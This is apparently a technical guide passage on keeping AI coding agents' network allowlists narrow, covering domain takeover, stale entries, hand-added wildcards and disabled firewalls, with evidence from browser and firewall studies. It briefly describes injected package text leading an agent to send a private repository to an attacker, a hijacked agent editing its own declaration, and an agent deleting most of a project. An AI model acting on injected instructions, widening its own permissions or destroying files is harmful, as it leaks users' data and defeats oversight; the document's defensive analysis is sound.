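The extra context also helps with security alerts. OpenAI notes that conventional logs mostly record what happened, such as an attempted connection, but not what the user intended. An AI triage agent therefore reads the original request and the surrounding tool activity, and the security team reviews its analysis to separate expected behavior from mistakes and real incidents. These detailed logs can contain private data, so the team has to restrict access to them.

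Even detailed network logs have the gaps described earlier. A plain allow or deny event doesn't show what the agent sent to a permitted host, or whether the task required a host that the proxy refused. The proxy also logs nothing when the agent guesses an answer instead of making a request, or when a tool bypasses the proxy.

### When a destination changes behind its name

If a company lets a domain expire, a stranger can buy it. A subdomain can also keep pointing to a cloud service that its owner has given up, which may let someone else claim that service and receive the traffic. In either case, the hostname on the allowlist stays the same, so the proxy keeps permitting it. Pandey and colleagues found 75 skills that depended on a host prone to takeover.

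To detect a change of owner, the team has to look outside the project, at domain registration records and at whether a subdomain now points to a different provider. A changed IP address is a poor signal by itself, since large services change addresses often. A change of function is harder to detect. If a documentation site starts hosting user uploads, the team will notice only by reading the site's announcements or revisiting it. Path and method rules limit the damage, because a rule that permits reading certain pages does not permit uploads through a new feature.

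Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers in the official registry and found that 370, or 4.2%, had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry name. He thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Automatic regeneration can make this worse. If the compiler looks up a server's endpoint in the registry and the host has changed, it will replace the old host with the new one on the list, whoever made the change. Under the old list, the proxy would refuse the new host and someone would investigate. Kraishan recommends that clients record the endpoint's host on first use and ask for consent again if it changes. A team that generates its list from the registry can do the same by saving the resolved hosts and requiring a person to approve any change.

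### Entries that nobody uses

Permissions accumulate because an extra host, unlike a missing one, doesn't break anything. Suppose the dependency agent's team moves from Slack to another chat service. The agent can't post there until someone declares the new host, but it works fine with slack.com and hooks.slack.com still on the list, and data can still leak through them. Deriving the list again removes the Slack entries only if someone has deleted the Slack declaration.

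Tools can also stop working without anyone removing them. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote MCP servers that were working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks, mostly because of faulty deployments. Each broken server's host stays on its users' allowlists until someone removes it.

The usual remedy is a report of entries with no recent traffic. Google Cloud's *Firewall Insights categories and states* describes such a report for firewall rules and warns that it is accurate only if logging was on for the whole period. For an agent's list, the report should count traffic to each hostname separately, because an entry for `*.pypi.org` would appear to be in use if the agent contacted pypi.org, even if it never contacted upload.pypi.org.

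Deleting unused entries automatically is risky. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a feature that flags account permissions with no activity in the past 90 days, a period that customers cannot change. If a job runs on July 1 and October 1, the gap is 92 days, so a 90-day rule would flag its permissions just before the next run. AWS only reports the finding and closes it once the permission is in use again, but deleting the corresponding allowlist entry would break the October job. *IAM Access Analyzer finds unused access but enforcement stays manual* notes more generally that such a tool has no information about future use or rare operational needs.

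Irregular needs cause the same problem. The dependency agent needs hooks.slack.com in perhaps 1% of its daily runs, so there is about a 40% chance that the host goes unused for 90 days in a row, and about a 3% chance that it goes unused for a year. A 90-day limit would therefore often remove the host the agent needs for its most urgent messages.

The team can avoid this by recording how often it expects the work to use each host, and setting the limit to at least twice the expected interval. When an entry passes its limit, its owner can first block it in a test run that triggers the rare task. If a quarterly job has its own schedule, the team can put its hosts on a separate list that applies only to that job, so they stay blocked for the rest of the quarter.

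### A version update that adds a telemetry host

Suppose the dependency agent posts through a chat tool that runs as a local MCP server, and the team has not pinned the tool's version. One night, the agent installs version 4.2.0, which sends crash reports to metrics.example.net. The vendor has added that host to the tool's declaration, but the team's list still comes from version 4.1.0. An automatic comparison with the previous night's run gives this result:

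| Item | Previous run | This run |
|---|---|---|
| chat tool version | 4.1.0 | 4.2.0 |
| api.github.com, pypi.org, slack.com | allowed | allowed |
| metrics.example.net | no requests | 3 requests, all denied |
| task | completed | completed |

Because the host is new and the proxy refused it, the monitoring system sends an alert:

```text
New refused host: metrics.example.net, port 443
Program: chat tool 4.2.0 (first run with this version)
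Runs affected: 1
Task result: pull request opened, chat note posted
Declared by: chat tool 4.2.0, not yet in the approved list
```

The next morning, the scheduled job recompiles the list using the new version's declaration and fails with one difference:

```text
  api.github.com
  hooks.slack.com
+ metrics.example.net    (chat tool 4.2.0)
  pypi.org
  slack.com
```

A maintainer reviews the job's output before deployment. Without that review, the vendor's declaration would have opened the new host that morning. The maintainer reads the release notes, which describe the crash reports and a setting that turns them off. Because crash reports can include fragments of messages or code, and the agent completed its task without sending any, the maintainer disables the reports, adds metrics.example.net to the project's denied hosts with the reason, and pins the tool to 4.2.0. When the job compiles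 the list again, it subtracts the denied host, so the output matches the approved list and the check passes.

Some products have a built-in queue for these decisions. NVIDIA's Policy Advisor shows each proposed rule with its rationale, program and endpoint. NVIDIA advises developers to approve a rule only if it matches the access they intend to grant.

If the chat tool had stopped posting, the maintainer would have tested whether the tool needed the new host. If it did, the maintainer would have weighed adding the host to the allowlist against staying on 4.1.0. If neither the release notes nor the vendor could explain the host, it would have been safer to return to 4.1.0, keep the logs and treat the update as a possible compromise.

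## When developers widen the list by hand

The maintainer who rejected the telemetry host could consult a finished run and clear release notes. A developer with a failed build often has neither, and the quickest fix is usually to widen the allowlist by hand.

### From a failed build to a wildcard

Suppose the team now wants the dependency agent to run the project's tests against each new release before it opens a pull request. The agent has to install packages to do this, and the first installation fails because the proxy refuses connections to files.pythonhosted.org. The error from `pip` includes the hostname, so a developer adds it to the list. The second run gets further but fails when one package tries to download a compiled file from builds.storage.example.com during installation. The package's install script replaces the proxy's refusal with a vaguer message, "could not fetch component".

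The developer can't find the host in the package's documentation, so they add `"*" = "allow"` to check whether the network is the cause. The build passes and the developer starts on the next task. The entry stays because nothing fails afterwards. Under Codex's matching rules, the list's reach changes like this:

| List | What the agent's commands can reach | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Derived list | api.github.com, hooks.slack.com, pypi.org, slack.com and the model provider | fails |
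| With files.pythonhosted.org | those five hosts and one more | fails |
| With `*` | every public host except metrics.example.net | passes |
| Exact correction | the original five, files.pythonhosted.org and builds.storage.example.com | passes |

The agent needed two more hosts but got access to almost the entire public internet. According to OpenAI, a global `*` doesn't open private addresses and a denial still overrides it, so internal machines and the telemetry host stay blocked. But instructions injected into a package description could now make the agent send the private repository directly to an attacker's server. The named allow entries also no longer have any effect, so a later reader can't tell which of them the agent needs.

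A narrower wildcard may not be much safer. GitLab rejects a bare `*`, which would have stopped this edit, but it accepts entries such as `*.storage.example.com`. If the storage service gives every customer a subdomain, that entry also covers any account an attacker opens there. GitLab's recommended bundle includes such an entry for Amazon's storage service, `*.s3.amazonaws.com`.

### Common edits and how to reverse them

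| What the developer did | How it shows | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a wildcard in place of a host | the log contains permitted hosts that no tool declares | declare the hosts the work needs, remove the wildcard and run the task again |
| Copied another project's list | some entries match no tool and have no traffic | compile the project's own declaration and run the test tasks |
| Turned filtering off to debug | the log has no refusals, and a request to example.com succeeds | turn filtering on and repeat the two test requests |
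| Saved an approval meant for one session | the same task works on one machine and fails on another | clear the saved approvals and declare what the task still needs |
| Edited the generated file | a freshly compiled list differs from the saved one | move the host into the declaration and compile again |

A copied list also includes the other team's wildcards and emergency fixes, without the reasons for them. If the dependency agent's team copied a list from a project that publishes packages, the agent would gain access to upload.pypi.org.

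Saved approvals tend to cover more than the action the user reviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt for a shell script that replaces one word in one file. The user chose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file. Similarly, when a developer approves one download and saves the approval for that host, the rule permits every later request to the host, including uploads. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do.

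The next compilation overwrites any edit to the generated file, and the build fails again. A developer who has fixed the same problem twice may blame the compiler and stop running it. The team then has a hand-written list, and removing a tool no longer removes its hosts from it.

### Settings that turn filtering off

A developer can also leave the list untouched and stop enforcing it. Codex commands have unrestricted network access when networking is on and the proxy is off, so a reviewer could read a careful set of domain rules that nothing enforces. The `--yolo` option goes further by removing the sandbox and the approval prompts and changing the web search default from cached results to live ones.

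GitHub Agentic Workflows have a comparable switch. According to GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*, `sandbox.agent: false` disables the agent's firewall but leaves the MCP gateway running. GitHub says this is useful during development or when the firewall is incompatible with a workflow, but recommends keeping the firewall on in production.

Turning the firewall off is a poor way to debug because the firewall also logs network activity. If the build then passes, the developer knows the firewall was blocking something but has no log to identify the host. Raising the firewall's log level to `debug` keeps the network protected and the log available.

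Developers sometimes have to loosen a setting to make a small, legitimate change. For example, one of GitHub's guides says to turn off strict mode before declaring slack.com. Strict mode also rejects a bare `*`, which would allow every host, so a developer who turns it off to add one chat host loses that protection.

GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a settings page for the Copilot cloud agent where a repository's administrator can add a host or disable the firewall entirely. An administrator who doesn't know the name of the right host can still disable the firewall.

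By default, Docker lets a sandbox reach any host if the sandbox runs somewhere other than the user's own machine. This policy, called "Open", applies unless the user changes the account setting. Docker combines the allow rules from all policies, so a custom policy with three hosts restricts nothing while "Open" still applies.

### Evidence from browsers and corporate firewalls

People have maintained Content Security Policies, the browser allowlists described earlier, by hand for much longer than agent allowlists. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) extracted 26,011 distinct policies from a Google index of about 106 billion pages and judged that attackers could get around 94.72% of the policies.

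Most of those failures came from a setting that permits scripts written into the page itself, which has no equivalent in an agent's list, so the figures on hosts are more relevant. Of the 22,425 policies meant to stop injected scripts, 21% contained a general wildcard or permitted every host that uses HTTP or HTTPS. Very short lists were fairly safe, but the median policy had 12 hosts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of the policies of that length. Of the 15 hosts that owners listed most often, 14 offered a function an attacker could use to run a script. The owners had listed each host for one function but permitted all its functions, as an agent's operator does with api.github.com.

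In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to study how lists changed across 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Airbnb started testing a list of 17 script hosts in November 2014 and had 21 by March 27, 2015. The next day it changed to a policy that permitted any HTTPS host. Between late May 2015 and December 2017, Airbnb edited its enforced policy 222 times, and every version permitted any HTTPS host. It began enforcing a limited list in January 2018, went back to the open policy three days later, and restored a limited list in March.

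Airbnb eventually succeeded, but 227 sites abandoned a policy they had used for at least a month. Of 449 sites that tested content restrictions in report-only mode, 130 later enforced some.

Hand-typed entries also contained simple mistakes. Among 373 sites that listed script hosts by name, 50 trusted a domain that had expired, contained a probable typo or pointed to a private address. Experian's policy permitted a misspelled domain, optmster.com, for seven months. Compiling a list from a declaration would not catch a typo that was already in the declaration.

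Studies of corporate firewalls found similar problems in older, larger rule sets. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, checked 37 rule sets from one vendor's firewalls for 12 errors, such as letting any outside service into the network. Nine of the errors appeared in more than half of the rule sets. Errors rose with complexity, which he defined as

C = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

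The objects are the hosts and networks that the rules can refer to, and i is the number of network interfaces on the firewall. His data fit a formula of about ln(C) + 1.5 errors, so a tenfold increase in the complexity C adds roughly 2.3 errors.

Better defaults helped less than Wool had hoped. The vendor's changes to its default settings could have removed five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.6 to 7.2. He thinks this is probably because customers who upgraded kept their old rules. An agent vendor that tightens its default list faces the same problem, because the change doesn't affect a project whose own list contains `*`.

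Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, repeated the work, checking 84 rule sets from two vendors for 36 errors. More complex rule sets still had more errors, but newer software versions no longer had fewer errors. The most common error concerned outgoing traffic. More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 internal addresses send email directly to the internet, which in a large company bypasses the mail server.

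Both of Wool's samples came from organizations that had sought firewall audits, run with software whose development he led, so they may overstate how bad firewalls were in general. He also saw each rule set only once and could not tell whether an administrator had widened it under pressure or written it badly from the start. The browser and firewall studies show that people struggle to keep long lists narrow, but none compared hand-written lists with derived ones, so they don't show how much a compiler would have helped.

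### Evidence on agents

Little evidence exists on how often people widen an agent's network list by hand. The nearest studies examine other settings.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 3,171 public repositories that contain agent configuration. Of the 2,660 with an assembled agent setup, 165 (6.2%) approved a broad class of commands in advance, either in the settings or in a skill. One example is `Bash(python:*)`, which doesn't restrict which Python program the agent may run. These approvals cover commands, and the programs they allow can still contact only the hosts that the network rules permit. Kapner and colleagues don't assume that the broad approvals were mistakes. Public repositories leave out the settings that developers keep on their own machines, where a hasty approval is most likely to end up.

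*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had exactly one commit, so nobody had edited them since adding them. This fits the pattern of an entry that someone adds and never revisits. However, only 31 of the files declared any permissions, so the figure mostly describes instructions to agents, and some of the files may have been new.

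### Remedies and what they cost

#### Changing the declaration

Adding the wildcard took one line, while the correct fix requires developers to edit the declaration, compile the list and have the change reviewed. A team can make the correct fix easier with a single command that adds a host to the declaration, compiles the list and prints the difference. A comment at the top of the generated file can point developers to the command. Someone has to build and maintain this tooling, and the developer still has to wait for the new list to reach the enforcement point.

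A stricter option is to let only the automated build write the generated file. That prevents hand edits, but it also prevents an emergency fix when the build system is broken.

#### Error messages that name the host

The developer in the example added `*` because the install script's message left out the hostname. The proxy knew it, so the job could have printed the proxy's refusals whenever a run failed:

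```text
Blocked: builds.storage.example.com, port 443
Program: install script of imagelib 3.1
Reason: no entry permits this host
Next step: if the work needs it, add it to declaration.yaml and recompile
```

GitHub's command for listing blocked domains comes close to this, but it also recommends a fix, which often allows more access than the developer needs. For pypi.org, it recommends the whole `python` group, as the compiler does. When strict mode rejects an unknown domain, the error message recommends `strict: false`. Developers in a hurry will probably follow the message, so it should recommend the exact host.

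A clear message makes it as easy to permit an attacker's host as a legitimate one. Naming the program in the message helps, because a developer may notice that the request came from a script the agent wrote. The agent can read the message too, and a hijacked agent could try to edit its own declaration. Codex's default sandbox protects its own settings by keeping an existing `.codex` directory read-only, even inside folders where the agent can write. A team that stores the declaration elsewhere needs similar protection.

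#### Code-owner review

Many code-hosting services let a team name owners for particular files and require their approval for any change. This arrangement suits GitLab's agents because *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* puts the network policy in a repository file that branch protection and merge-request approval can cover. GitLab warns that changes to this file affect people besides the user who commits them.

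The rule should cover the declaration and every file that can turn filtering off. Otherwise, a developer who can't get a host approved can turn filtering off instead.

Review takes time, and reviewers need to know how the product interprets each entry. In their study, Kapner and colleagues first counted wildcard approvals for the command `find` as broad, because `find` can run other programs. Claude Code excludes that use from wildcard approvals, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and take a dangerous entry for a narrow one. Showing the compiled hosts next to the edited line would help reviewers avoid both mistakes.

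#### Exceptions with an owner and an expiry date

Some hosts don't belong in the declaration, because the need is temporary or nobody yet understands it. The team can keep these in a separate file, which survives each compilation:

```yaml
exceptions:
  - host: builds.storage.example.com
    port: 443
    reason: compiled file for imagelib 3.1
    owner: maria
    expires: 2026-12-19
```

The compiler drops exceptions whose expiry date has passed and adds the rest to the derived hosts. It then subtracts denied hosts and applies the administrator's ceiling, so an exception can't override either. A domain rule in Codex contains only a host and the word "allow" or "deny", so the enforcement point can't check the expiry date. The compiler therefore has to run on a schedule, or an expired exception stays in force until someone recompiles the list.

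When an exception expires, it can break a working build if the team has forgotten the date. Warning the owner a week ahead reduces the surprise, provided the owner still works there. Owners may also renew exceptions out of habit. Allowing only one renewal can prevent this, because the team must then either declare the host or remove it.

Codex can do something similar for settings on a developer's machine. It has requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Codex restores the managed defaults the next time it starts. If an administrator turns network access off as a managed default, a developer can turn it on to debug a build and doesn't have to remember to turn it off again.

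#### An administrator's ceiling

A ceiling set by an administrator limits the damage from a careless edit, whatever the project's own files contain. In Codex, an administrator can forbid the full-access mode, and doing so also blocks `--yolo`. Managed network rules can also start the filtering proxy for users who never turned it on.

Organizations that use the Copilot cloud agent gained similar controls in April 2026, as GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes. Administrators can keep the firewall on in every repository and block hosts from being added at the repository level. By default, though, each repository has its own firewall settings, so there is no organization-wide limit until an administrator sets one.

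The drawback is that developers must ask a central team for every host outside the ceiling, and that team knows less about the build than they do and has requests from other projects to answer.

### Whether slow approval backfires

Reviews and ceilings both add delay, and a developer who has to wait two days for a host to be added may turn the filter off instead. The agent would then have wider access than under a more permissive list that developers were willing to leave on.

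People do loosen restrictions that block their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incidents and flaws, and in 41 of them the sandbox fitted the work badly, for example by blocking test suites or project builds. Some products then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and the paper concludes that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

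These reports concern files, and the researchers collected them because something had gone wrong. The reports show that people disable controls that get in their way, but not how often. They also don't show that people did this because they had to wait for approval, since in most of these products the user could approve the action immediately.

In the browser study, Roth and colleagues attribute the abandoned policies to the difficulty of keeping a list both secure and functional, not to slow approval. If that also holds for agents, reducing unnecessary refusals would help more than speeding up approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved actions inside a sandbox, but automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox's limits are right.

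Even so, a team can remove most of the delay and keep the review. A developer could immediately add one exact host for up to a week, under their own name, if it is within the administrator's ceiling and they can explain why the work needs it. A code owner would check the entry on the next working day. Wildcards, hosts where outsiders can collect data, and any setting that turns filtering off would still need approval first.

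In the example, this would have fixed the build within minutes and opened one extra host for a week instead of the whole internet indefinitely. A developer under pressure could still accept a bad host, and an agent with private data could leak that data before anyone reviews the change. If the host lies outside the ceiling, the developer can run the failing task in a test environment without private data while waiting for a decision.

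A team can test the objection by logging how long each request waits and when anyone turns filtering off. If people turn it off mainly after long waits, the team needs faster reviews. If they turn it off after repeated refusals of hosts the work plainly needs, the declaration is incomplete, which faster reviews won't fix.
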